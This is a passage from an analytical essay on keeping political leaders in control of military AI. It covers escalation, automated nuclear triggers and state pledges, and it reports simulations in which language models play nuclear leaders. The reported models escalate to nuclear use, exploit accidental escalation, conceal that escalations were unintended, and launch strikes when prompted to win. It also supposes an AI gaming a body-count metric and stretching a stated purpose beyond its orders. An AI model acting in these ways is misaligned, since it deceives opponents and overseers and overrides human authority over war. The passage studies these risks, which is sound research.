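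In *The Limits of Air Power* (1989), the historian Mark Clodfelter distinguishes positive objectives, which a government achieves by applying force, from negative ones, which it achieves by holding force back. Johnson's control of targets served his negative objective of keeping China out. It did much less for the positive one, because choosing between two bridges matters little if destroying both would not change the enemy's mind. American commanders argued at the time that heavier and faster bombing would have worked. Clodfelter doubts this because the guerrilla war of those years depended very little on anything bombers could reach.

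Kennedy had a workable purpose but lacked facts about what was happening at sea. Johnson had a good deal of information about each target, but his theory of how the bombing would produce a settlement was unsound. Kennedy would not have learned about the torpedo by exercising more detailed control. Such control may have made Johnson's problem worse by filling his meetings with discussion of targets when he needed to ask whether to bomb at all.

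### When the measure replaces the purpose

In the ground war in South Vietnam, the political choice lay in how commanders measured success. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, connects this to McNamara, who used methods from the Ford Motor Company to compare military programmes by their measurable results. Captured territory meant little in a guerrilla war, so commanders used the number of enemy dead to measure progress. Units exaggerated the figures to please their superiors, and even an honest count would not have measured how determined the Viet Cong, the southern communist guerrillas, were to keep fighting. Gallitelli cites General Douglas Kinnard's finding that only 2% of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure.

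In Clausewitz's terms, the political purpose was a non-communist South Vietnam that could survive, and the military aim was to wear down the enemy's forces. The body count measured progress toward the aim, so it was only an indirect measure of progress toward the purpose. If a sweep through a district killed 50 guerrillas but the damage it did led 60 villagers to join them, the body count would rise by 50 even though the guerrillas had gained ten fighters overall and the government had lost the district's support.

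Soldiers falsified the count of enemy dead partly because their careers depended on it. An AI has no career, but if developers score it on enemy dead, it will have a similar reason to classify doubtful bodies as guerrillas. Even with accurate figures, it would favor operations that kill over operations that persuade. An AI service needs some measure of success for each task, and choosing that measure is a political decision that affects thousands of smaller ones. Leaders can make that choice themselves without approving every patrol. They would also need to use other AI services, scored differently, to check whether the measure still matched their purpose.

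### Where prediction and judgment blur

The services model relies on a division in which machines predict and people judge. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) argues that this division will break down in practice. The OODA loop is US Air Force colonel John Boyd's account of how people in a fight observe, orient, decide and act. For Boyd, a person's orientation (their experience, culture and sense of the situation) affects both what they notice and what they decide. On this view, a system that selects and combines information for a commander has already done part of the orienting.

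A colour on a screen shows how this can happen. Suppose a service estimates a 70% chance that a sonar contact is one of B's attack submarines and a 30% chance that it belongs to C. Let M be the cost of letting an enemy submarine go and W the cost of attacking C's by mistake. If p is the probability that the submarine is B's, attacking is better when:

p > W / (W + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and the contact should appear in red as a target. If attacking C is four times as bad as the other mistake, the threshold is 80%, and the contact should not appear in red. An engineer who colours everything above 50% red has therefore decided that the two mistakes are equally bad, but the officer who sees the red mark may take it for a forecast.

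A's cabinet could itself set the ratio of W to M and require the display to show the probability, which would fix this fault. But the ratio would change whenever relations with C changed, and a large military system contains many such thresholds. Johnson also expects habit, bureaucratic pressure and the fear of falling behind a rival to weaken any boundary an armed force draws. He concludes that confining AI to tactical tasks will do little to limit its strategic effects, because tactical decisions "invariably have strategic effects".

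"Invariably" is too strong, since most turns of a convoy don't affect anyone's war aims. A weaker version would still be a problem for the services model, because if one choice in several hundred is political and looks like the others, somebody has to find it. Johnson's answer is more human involvement at every level of command. That fits the claim that people should decide, but many of those people would be lieutenants, far from the political leaders the authority claim is about.

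### Referring doubtful cases upward

A government could order its AI services to stop and ask whenever a choice might be political. This works for cases that drafters foresee, such as a target in a third country. It would not have helped much with B-59, because the destroyers were using a signal that the secretary of defense had approved, so their crews had no reason to think they were making a political decision. A more cautious rule might require the services to ask whenever an important fact was unknown, as the submarine's armament was. But so much is unknown in war that they would have to ask constantly.

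Suppose A's services make 2,000 choices a day, ten of which are political. A screening system catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The cabinet would receive about 109 referrals a day, nine of them political. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 18 hours, and the cabinet would still miss one political choice. A stricter screen that flagged 0.5% of routine choices and caught six of the political ones would cut the review to under three hours, but the cabinet would miss four political choices a day.

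Officers could sort the referrals before they reached the cabinet, as staffs already do, but the officers would then be deciding which questions were political. Johnson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in complicated systems such as nuclear plants. Perrow found that complex systems need people on the spot to make decisions, while systems whose processes quickly affect one another need central control. Some systems need both at once. War at sea, with many fast-moving ships and little information, seems to be one of them.

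Better communications may tempt leaders to interfere in decisions that subordinates did not need to refer to them. Johnson calls senior commanders who run small actions from a distance "tactical generals". Junior officers under such commanders get little practice in judging for themselves, and they may need that practice if the enemy jams their communications.

### Predicted disapproval, cautious defaults and expiry dates

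Drexler's suggestion that AI systems learn what people would object to deals with part of the recognition problem, and has a real advantage over a written rule. A good model could have inferred from Kennedy's telephone call of 23 October that he would object to anything a submarine crew might mistake for an attack. That would include cannon fire past B-59, even though the procedure did not mention it.

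The model could not have had information about the nuclear torpedo, however, and leaders make too few rulings of this kind to provide much training data. It would also reproduce the leaders' errors. A system trained on Lyndon Johnson's decisions about targets would have become good at predicting which bridges he would refuse to bomb, but nothing in its training would have led it to warn that bombing bridges was not going to end the war.

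Limits can also tighten by default, so that a service's permissions shrink when it loses contact or an assumption fails. A's services did this in the blockade when they cancelled a convoy after the sinking of C's freighter. But an opponent can learn to trigger the default. If sinking one neutral ship is enough to stop A's convoys, B has an easy way to win. McNamara's objection to Kennedy also applies. Holding fire near a submarine can lead to the loss of a ship and its crew, and the loss of an American destroyer would itself have pushed the two countries towards war. The cautious choice therefore differs between tasks, and leaders have to decide the default for each.

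Renewing orders frequently would have helped at the end of the Cuban crisis. On 30 October, two days after the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, the crew of the USS Speed reported that they had not tried the surfacing signals on the submarine B-36 because they considered the signals part of a quarantine that had been lifted. Yet the Archive's chronology describes helicopters dropping explosive charges near B-36 when it surfaced the next morning. If the signalling order had expired with the quarantine, the crews would not have had to decide for themselves whether it still applied.

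An expiry date does not ensure that leaders will reconsider an order before renewing it. Johnson's lunches gave him regular chances to reconsider the bombing, and for three years he mostly used them to approve more targets. Orders that expire sooner also have to be renewed more often. If A has 30 standing orders, renewing each one every fortnight means about two renewals a day, which a cabinet might be able to review carefully. Renewing them all daily means 30 a day, and ministers would soon be signing them without reading them.

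### Moving the boundary

These remedies reduce the number of political choices that leaders miss, but none restores the clean sequence in the argument's fifth premise, because some of the bounded tasks will still contain trade-offs that nobody has noticed. The claim about leaders' authority also has to be weaker. Leaders can reserve every deliberate decision to widen a war for themselves, but for choices that nobody recognises as political, they can only decide how much risk to accept and answer for the result.

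None of this makes a persistent agent more attractive. An agent whose lasting aim was American security would have known no more about B-59's torpedo than the Navy did. It might have looked harder for political side effects, but a government can assign that search as a task, just as it can assign the monthly review of threats to the island.

Armies have long dealt with incomplete orders by telling subordinates the purpose as well as the task, a practice called mission command. An officer who knows why he is holding a bridge can abandon it when that reason no longer applies. A's cabinet could likewise tell its convoy services that it wants the island for the sake of shipping and would rather lose it than fight C. This need not give the services a lasting goal, since the information can lapse with the order. The risk is that a capable system will use the purpose to justify something the order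 does not permit. A reasonable rule is that the AI may use the stated purpose only to narrow what it does. The services could then call off a permitted attack because it might draw in C, but they could not launch a forbidden one to help the shipping.

That rule works badly when holding back is as dangerous as acting and nobody can recognise a fatal mistake in time. Hunting submarines near a nuclear power's missile submarines is one example. Better instructions would not make it much safer, so the decision for leaders is whether to begin the operation at all.

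## Do speed and credible threats force leaders to hand over control?

Leaders who think hard before starting an operation can still lose control of it if events move faster than they can meet to make decisions. They may also have a reason to give up control on purpose, because an opponent may take a threat more seriously if nobody can call it off. If either point is right, a state that requires humans to make every decision to widen a war could lose to one that doesn't.

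### Drexler's answer to the speed objection

Drexler leaves fast exchanges such as missile defence to machines. He compares them to high-frequency financial trading, where anyone who refuses to use AI control may lose. He thinks the quality of a strategic plan matters more than how quickly someone writes it. Leaders who must choose in a hurry can scan a menu of good options and make a "quick, gut choice", although a deadline may also change which options an AI offers. They can also approve conditional plans beforehand, with plenty of flexibility for extraordinary circumstances.

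That leaves crises that are sudden, large, unforeseen and too fast for any person to manage. Drexler expects these to be rare, particularly if leaders have already taken superintelligent advice. But if such a crisis had a 1% chance each year, the chance of at least one in 50 years would be about 40%. He also says defenders could give their security systems far more resources than an attacker has. This may be true against a rogue AI agent, the threat he has in mind there, but A can't count on it against B, which has its own AI services.

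### Flash war

Financial trading is also the standard example of how quickly automated systems can go wrong. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading helped wipe about a trillion dollars off the American stock market in minutes, though prices soon recovered. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, fears a "flash war", in which two automated forces react to each other so quickly that people can't stop the fighting from escalating. His think tank, CNAS, has an early version of his argument on its website (2018). Stock exchanges now have circuit breakers that suspend trading when prices move too fast, but Scharre told the podcast 80,000 Hours that nobody can pause a war that way.

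The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes an automatic safeguard, similar to a trading halt on a financial exchange, that would restrict what AI systems may do once a conflict passes a set intensity. This is harder to do in a conflict because a state can halt only its own forces, whereas an exchange can halt every trader at once.

Even so, A can do a good deal alone. Suppose each side's system answers every attack with a fixed multiple of the force it has just received. If both use a multiple of 1.2, a fight that starts with one missile grows to about 38 missiles by the twentieth response. At one response every 30 seconds, that takes ten minutes. Call A's multiple a and B's multiple b. A full round multiplies the force by a × b, so:

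- if ab is above 1, the fight grows
- if ab is below 1, it dies down

If b is 1.2, A can stop the fight from growing by keeping a below about 0.83. Its cabinet can set this limit before the fighting starts and doesn't need to follow the exchange missile by missile. But A must then always hit back with less than it received, and B may exploit this by raising its own multiple. Real forces also don't respond in fixed proportions, since losing one warning radar may alarm a government more than losing 100 decoys.

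Purely defensive fire carries less of this risk, because shooting down a missile gives the other side little reason to retaliate. Scharre notes that warships have had automatic defensive modes since the 1980s, though Patriot air-defence batteries were involved in friendly-fire accidents in 2003. A's blockade orders, which let ships defend themselves but not attack B's territory, are therefore a sensible limit here too.

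Scharre worries that competition will erode such limits. He quotes Robert Work, the former deputy secretary of defense, asking how the United States would respond if its rivals' machines made faster but worse decisions. Scharre thinks the pace of war may not exceed what people can control for several decades. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes wider fears, including that planners will rely on brittle AI recommendations and that states will misjudge how AI has changed the balance of power. No flash war has happened yet, so most of the evidence comes from analogy and games.

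### A wargame with autonomous forces

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes one such game. In its scenario, China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all of them had AI and autonomous systems. Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the designers wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed would cause escalation at the same speed.

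In this game, the machines escalated in ways that the players had not expected and couldn't manage. The designers had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone caring, but the fighting grew until it killed people, and Wong recalls that it was a different game after the first deaths. The game is an example of fast tactical exchanges adding up to a strategic change that no player had chosen. However, a single exploratory game can't show how often this would happen, and its designers had to guess how future machines would behave.

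RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate. Burgess Laird, who contributed to the report, gives an example in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). If one side slows its attacks to make room for diplomacy, weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity may treat the lull as a chance to advance.

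A's cabinet could prevent some of this by ordering its services to hold their positions and report whenever B's attacks fall by half. B might only be regrouping, but an hour's pause would often do little harm to A, and the cabinet could use the hour to ask B what it meant by the reduction.

Laird also warns that fast weapons create pressure to strike first, and this problem remains even if leaders make every decision themselves. Suppose A would lose 60 if it started the war, 100 if B struck first, and nothing if neither attacked. A then has a lower expected loss from striking first if the chance that B will attack is above 60%. If faster weapons raise the loss from being struck first to 150, the threshold falls to 40%. B can make the same calculation, and each side's fear of being attacked gives the other more reason to fear an attack.

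Giving A's decision to an AI would not change these figures. A could improve them by hiding or dispersing its forces so that a surprise attack would destroy fewer. A would then lose less by waiting, and its leaders would have more time to think.

### Prepared plans in July 1914

Conditional plans let leaders deliberate before a crisis, but the plans may not suit the crisis that occurs. On 29 July 1914 Tsar Nicholas II of Russia approved general mobilisation. That evening, after a telegram from the German emperor, Wilhelm II, he cancelled it and ordered mobilisation against Austria-Hungary alone. His generals had no good plan for this and warned that a partial mobilisation would disrupt a general one. The next day he gave way and ordered general mobilisation.

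Germany's plan for a war with Russia was to attack France first, through Belgium. The plan required the army to seize the Belgian fortress city of Liège within days, so Germany could not mobilise and then wait. On 1 August the German ambassador in London reported that Britain might keep France neutral if Germany did not attack it. Wilhelm told Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the General Staff and nephew of the general who had quarrelled with Bismarck, to send the army east instead. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men, which had taken a year of work to prepare. In 1913 the army had stopped updating its plan for an eastern deployment. That night Wilhelm learned that the ambassador had misunderstood the British, and he let the western attack go ahead.

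Historians disagree about how much these plans constrained leaders. Marc Trachtenberg argues that the statesmen of 1914 understood what mobilisation was likely to lead to and chose it anyway. Wilhelm also halted the advance into Luxembourg for several hours. Hermann von Staab, a German railway general, claimed after the war that the trains could have taken most of the army east, which would mean the plan was easier to change than Moltke told Wilhelm.

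Wilhelm's problem was that he had only one up-to-date plan and making another took a year. If AI planning services could draw up a workable eastern deployment overnight, a leader in his position would have a real choice. Speeding up planning can therefore increase leaders' control, even though faster fighting reduces it.

Even with new plans, one state's precautions could still set off another's. A's staff could look for this danger by having an AI simulate A's conditional plans against B's probable plans. The cabinet would also need to know which of its own plans, like Germany's in 1914, leave no time between getting ready and attacking.

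### The false warning of November 1979

A conditional plan also depends on someone or something judging correctly whether its condition holds. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado and at other American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane took off, the latter without the president. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and within about six minutes concluded that the alarm was false. Simulated data from a test had entered the live warning system, and the screens all showed the same attack only because the same computers supplied them.

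Scharre tells a similar story about Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported five American missiles. Petrov distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radars detected nothing. He also thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. He reported a malfunction, though he later said he had thought the alarm was about as likely to be real as false.

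These officers had good statistical reasons for doubt. Suppose a warning system never misses a real attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in 100,000, an alarm is about 100 times more likely to be false than real. Launching missiles after every alarm would nearly always be a mistake in peacetime. In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack might be one in 100 each day, and the same alarm would be about ten times more likely to be real than false. But human checks are least dependable in a crisis, when officers have more reason to believe an alarm and less time to investigate it.

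This calculation doesn't require a human. Scharre's interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, suggested that a language model might know enough about strategy to reason as Petrov did. AI could also help officers check an alarm. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile, and other systems that could detect a faulty sensor. Agahi also cautions that AI may lack the political context needed to tell whether a launch is a threat, and officers in a hurry may trust the software too readily.

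Letting an AI cast doubt on an alarm is much safer than letting it launch missiles in response to one. If the AI wrongly dismisses a real attack, a country whose forces can survive the attack can still retaliate, but nobody can undo a launch triggered by a false alarm.

### Why a leader might want to lose control

Schelling argued that a negotiator can gain power by giving up choices. Suppose A threatens to use nuclear weapons if B lands troops on an island. Once B lands, carrying out the threat would bring disaster on A as well, so B may expect A's president to back down. If she could not back down, B might not land at all. Strategists call this kind of self-binding "commitment".

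Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, retell Schelling's example of two mountain climbers tied together. One climber can't plausibly threaten to jump, since he would die too. But he can move closer to the edge, where either of them might slip, and the other may give in to avoid an accident. They also compare nuclear crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash.

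Governments can raise the risk of war by threatening in public or by keeping missiles ready to launch at short notice, but a person still has to give the final order, and an adversary may doubt that they would. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automation can remove much of this doubt, because a computer doesn't factor in how ruinous a launch would be unless it is programmed to. In the RAND wargame, some players had already used a milder version of this tactic, setting their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve.

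### Testing automated nuclear threats

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested the idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and President Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, people kept control of Russia's nuclear weapons, while in the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO's attack.

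Respondents in the first study read a sentence stating whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The later studies left this sentence out, which made the two versions more alike and the test harder. Members of the public each read one version, while the Members of Parliament (MPs) read both in random order. The table shows the difference automation made.

| Respondents | Estimated chance that Russia would carry out its threat | Support for defying the threat |
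|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Lower, with strong opposition up from 10.9% to 20% |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | Lower, but not by a statistically significant amount |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | About 39% for both versions | About 9 percentage points lower |

Automation made the MPs less willing to defy Russia, even though it didn't make them think a launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, and so wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Alternatively, the MPs may have thought that an automated threat would give them an easier excuse to offer voters if Britain backed down.

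The effects were also limited. In the first study, between 42% and 47% of respondents still supported defying Putin, depending on the version. Respondents learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed his order and that the automated system was on, but a real government might suspect a bluff. Members of the public in the first study put the chance of an accidental launch more than 13 points higher under automation, while the MPs showed no significant difference. Fear of an accident may make a threat more effective, but it is also a good reason not to build the system.

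In another version of the experiments, Russia made only a vague threat. The 2025 paper reports that both explicit threats were more credible and effective than the vague one. Compared with the vague threat, the automated one also made the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament. A state might therefore win one crisis with an automated threat and then face a better-armed opponent in the next.

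Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) applied their findings to current policy that August in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, warning that a state could use automation to protect a conquest. For example, Russia might invade Estonia or Poland and rely on an automated nuclear threat to keep the rest of NATO out. Some American writers, by contrast, want the United States to build an automated system to deter attacks on itself.

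### Commitment without an agent

The Soviet Union built something close to such a system, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found one and had lost contact with the leadership, it gave an officer in a protected bunker the authority to launch.

Dead Hand followed a conditional plan that Soviet leaders had approved. Very simple software could have carried out that plan, and the system had no persistent autonomous goal. An agent that weighed the consequences would make the threat less credible, because once B had landed on the island, an agent that wanted to keep A safe would have the same reason to back down as A's president. The commitment objection therefore gives little support to the view that war requires AI with lasting goals.

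An agent might still have one advantage over a simple rule, because it would be harder to work around. If A's system responds only to a landing, B can blockade the island or occupy a nearby reef. An AI could interpret a broader order, such as to respond to any serious attempt to take the island. But B would also find it harder to know what would set the system off, and might start a nuclear war by mistake.

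The choice to install a trigger is itself a political value judgment. Suppose that if A's president keeps control, there is a 20% chance that B will take the island and a 0.1% chance of nuclear war. An automatic trigger would cut the chance of a landing to 5%, but any landing would then mean nuclear war, and false alarms would add about another 1% to the risk. If the island is worth 1 and nuclear war would cost L, the expected losses are:

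- president in control: 0.20 + 0.001L
- automatic trigger: 0.06L

The trigger is better only if L is below about 3.4, which means that a nuclear war would be less than three and a half times as bad as losing the island. Hardly anyone would accept that. A more reliable trigger would be better for any value of L if it deterred B so well, and misfired so rarely, that the total risk of nuclear war was no more than 0.1%. But no government could be confident that the risk was that low, because it can't test the system in a real crisis.

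### Who may bind the next government?

Defenders of the authority claim can say that a president who installs a trigger has decided to widen the war, but in advance and for stated circumstances. That is fair if she can still switch it off. But B will then expect her to switch it off when the moment comes, which makes the threat much less believable. If she can't switch it off, the threat is more believable, but she no longer controls whether A goes to war. The machine would launch even if she learned that B's landing was a mistake, or lost an election to someone who promised to give up the island.

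A could hand over part of its control by letting the president cancel the order only after a two-day delay, or only with parliament's consent. Schwartz and Horowitz observe that a threat can work even if the target is unsure whether the system is on. Each arrangement gives up some control for some credibility, however, and a false alarm could start a war during the delay that makes the threat credible to B.

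The reasons for giving elected officials authority over war also count against letting them bind their successors irrevocably. If they did, the people who would suffer in a nuclear war could no longer change the policy by electing a new government. The case for their authority therefore allows conditional plans that leaders can cancel, but not an irrevocable order to widen a war. A state that accepts this limit may lose some bargaining power.

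A government can make its threats believable without handing the decision to a machine. During the Cold War, American troops in West Berlin could not have held the city against a Soviet attack, but the attack would have killed them and made it very hard for Washington to stay out. Britain leads a NATO force in Estonia that has a similar effect. Such a force makes it hard for a government to back down but still leaves the decision to that government. Retaliation is therefore less certain than it would be with a machine, but an accidental war is also less likely.

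A guaranteed response can even make leaders more patient. Accounts from people who worked on Dead Hand suggest that it was partly meant to reassure Soviet leaders that they did not have to launch at the first warning, because retaliation would follow even if they died. The Soviet Union kept the system secret, so it could do little to frighten the Americans, but it could still reassure Soviet leaders as long as they believed it would work.

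### What states have promised about nuclear weapons

Several nuclear powers have publicly rejected fully automatic launch. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States pledged to keep human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. After President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China met in Lima on 16 November 2024, the White House reported that both had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz note that Russia has made no such pledge.

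The 2022 pledge covers the information that leaders receive, so it limits how far AI can run the warning system. The statement from Lima mentions only the decision itself, so a president could order a launch because an AI had wrongly reported an attack and still comply with the statement.

American law is also fairly general. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. This policy rules out a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but it sets no minimum for the time or information the president must have.

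In 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, which called for human control over those systems. More than 100 states voted for it, but the United States and Russia, the largest nuclear powers, voted against it. Their votes suggest that they did not want the Assembly to set the terms, but not necessarily that they opposed human control, which the United States had already endorsed.

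*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* reports that 60 countries have endorsed a political declaration on responsible military use of AI. An early American draft included human control of nuclear weapons, but the final version of November 2023 left it out. The article also proposes an agreement for sharing information about autonomous military systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union.

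In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) call the progress since 2024 modest and China's agreement a valuable first step. They report that AI in nuclear operations is a low priority for the Pentagon, which is more interested in using AI for planning, intelligence and office work. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that states now need to turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

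Human control does not always mean control by political leaders. Dead Hand left the launch to a junior official in a bunker who had no contact with his government. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan also delegated authority to launch nuclear weapons in some circumstances. The authority claim requires control by political leaders, so a state that accepted it would have to limit such delegation as well as automation.

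Those leaders would need a warning they could check against independent sensors, and software that could not send a launch order by itself. Scharre says engineers face an "always/never" dilemma, because nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders a launch and never otherwise. Extra checks make an unauthorised launch less likely but may delay an authorised one. States can reduce this trade-off by making enough of their weapons hard to destroy, for example by putting them on submarines. A president who knows that these weapons would survive an attack can wait to see whether a missile warning is real.

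## What do AI models do when they are given the escalation decision?

Several nuclear powers have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear launches, but researchers have let AI models make the decision in simulations. These experiments give the model the president's role, which the authority claim forbids. They are still relevant to the argument because a model that has to choose between war and retreat must rank the outcomes somehow. Its choices give a rough idea of how it ranks them when nobody has told it how bad a war would be.

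### A tournament between nuclear leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two states loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has better technology and more warheads, while the other has a much larger army and a leader who likes taking risks.

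On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Payne adapted Kahn's ladder into 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities, and the models saw descriptions of the options without numbers. He also gave actions at the nuclear level a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally turning into a more severe action, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

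In 95% of the games, at least one side reached what Payne labels tactical nuclear use. That label covers every option from a limited strike upwards, including two that only threaten a strategic attack, so a game could count without either side using a nuclear weapon. Payne mentions only three cases in which a side made such a threat before either had used nuclear weapons. The share of games with actual nuclear use is therefore probably lower than 95%, but still high.

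| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached the nuclear-use band | All-out nuclear attacks it chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 1 |

The wins in the table exclude games that a model played against itself. GPT-5.2 also launched two all-out attacks by accident. It chose a final warning in one game and a set of tactical strikes in the other, but the accident rule raised both to the top of the scale.

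No model in the tournament chose any of the eight options that give something up, which range from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest move any model made was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, and this made up 6.9% of moves. Clausewitz expected a state that wanted little from a war to drop its demand when the war went badly, but the models never did so, though they sometimes fought less hard.

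The models also handled accidents poorly. At least one accident occurred in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although Payne's prompts invited them to consider doing so, and opponents interpreted the accidents as deliberate moves. Some models planned to exploit the confusion, reasoning that an opponent who thought them reckless might back down.

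Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. GPT-5.2 reached the nuclear-use band in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. In one of the games with a deadline, a race for mineral deposits, it was behind on the final turn. It reasoned that the alternative to a nuclear strike was "certain strategic defeat", launched a limited strike and won.

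With so few games, some of this could be luck, but luck alone is an unlikely explanation. If deadlines made no difference and GPT-5.2's six wins fell at random among its 12 games against other models, the chance that none would fall in the four open-ended games is about 3%. The larger problem is that the deadline games also had different stories from the open-ended ones. In one, the leader was told that survival required "decisive nuclear action" before the opponent was ready. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story.

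### Who decided what winning meant?

The rules set the models' aim in these games. On each turn, the side that took the more severe action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points ended the game. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, which could hurt a player later, but deaths were not part of the victory conditions. One game shows how much the rules rewarded escalation. Claude was almost four points ahead on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weak resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won outright.

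Payne uses territory as a proxy for strategic advantage in general. He assumes that a player wants its state to be secure, but notes that the code does not make this explicit. To score outcomes at all, he had to set L from the island example, the harm of general war relative to the value of the aim. Under his scoring, a nuclear exchange counted as a success if it gained enough territory.

When GPT-5.2 played against itself, neither side went beyond stating that it was considering nuclear weapons, and after 40 turns one side had lost about half a point of territory. A real government might well consider this the best result of the tournament, though Payne treats it as passivity that ended in stalemate.

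He suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind that raters prefer. He can't confirm this from outside OpenAI. If he is right, people who were probably not thinking about war helped decide how a simulated president would conduct one. In the open-ended games, that restraint mostly kept GPT-5.2 from using nuclear weapons, but it also made GPT-5.2 lose every game against another model. Under the authority claim, a government should decide whether such restraint is worth the losses.

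*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) describes a simpler experiment, in which nine models advised a country called Alpha on the last move of a ten-round board game. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and launching them would destroy its opponent, Beta, and win the game with no retaliation. In the prompt, Touchent told each model that its leadership expected it to win, and did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent varied Alpha's position so that, without a launch, it was sure to lose, level with Beta, or sure to win. Each model faced each position 30 times in each of four languages.

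The choices imply a price for Beta's destruction. Let winning be worth 1 and destroying Beta cost D. If Alpha's chance of winning without a launch is p, launching is better when:

1 − p > D

In the hopeless position p is 0, in the winning one it is 1, and we assume it is 0.5 when the sides are level. In English, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of the hopeless runs and in none of the others, which would put D between 0.5 and 1. GPT-5.2 launched every time, even when Alpha was certain to win anyway, so it behaved as if D were no more than zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 launched in 10% of the hopeless runs and 33% of the level ones. No fixed value of D explains that pattern, though with 30 runs of each position, the difference may be due to chance.

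The models made these trade-offs within a board game. People who play Risk wipe out whole armies without a qualm, and it would be unfair to infer from this what they would do in office. Touchent used the game format because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Those refusals are also evidence about the models, and the game format leaves them out.

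An instruction about language also changed the results. When Alpha was certain to win, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the ordinary English runs. When Touchent told it to write out all its analysis in English, the rate rose to 93%. With the same English prompt but an instruction to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%. In the main experiment, the Japanese reasoning often included moral cost and millions of lives, which the prompt had not mentioned. But five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language. With some models, a staff officer who chose the language of a report could unknowingly affect the advice on nuclear weapons.

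### A test without a scoreboard

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, uses 151 short scenarios based on research into past crises. It has no correct answers and no winner. Seventy-six of the scenarios concern escalation, and the rest cover arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons, and how to respond when another state builds them. The researchers put different real countries in the decision-maker's role and asked eight models each question five times, which produced about 380,000 responses.

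In the escalation scenarios, a model had five choices: not escalate, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force. Every model chose to use nuclear force in less than 2% of its responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were far more common. ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, chose one of the two nuclear options least often, in 8% of its responses, and GLM, another Chinese model, did so most often, in 23%.

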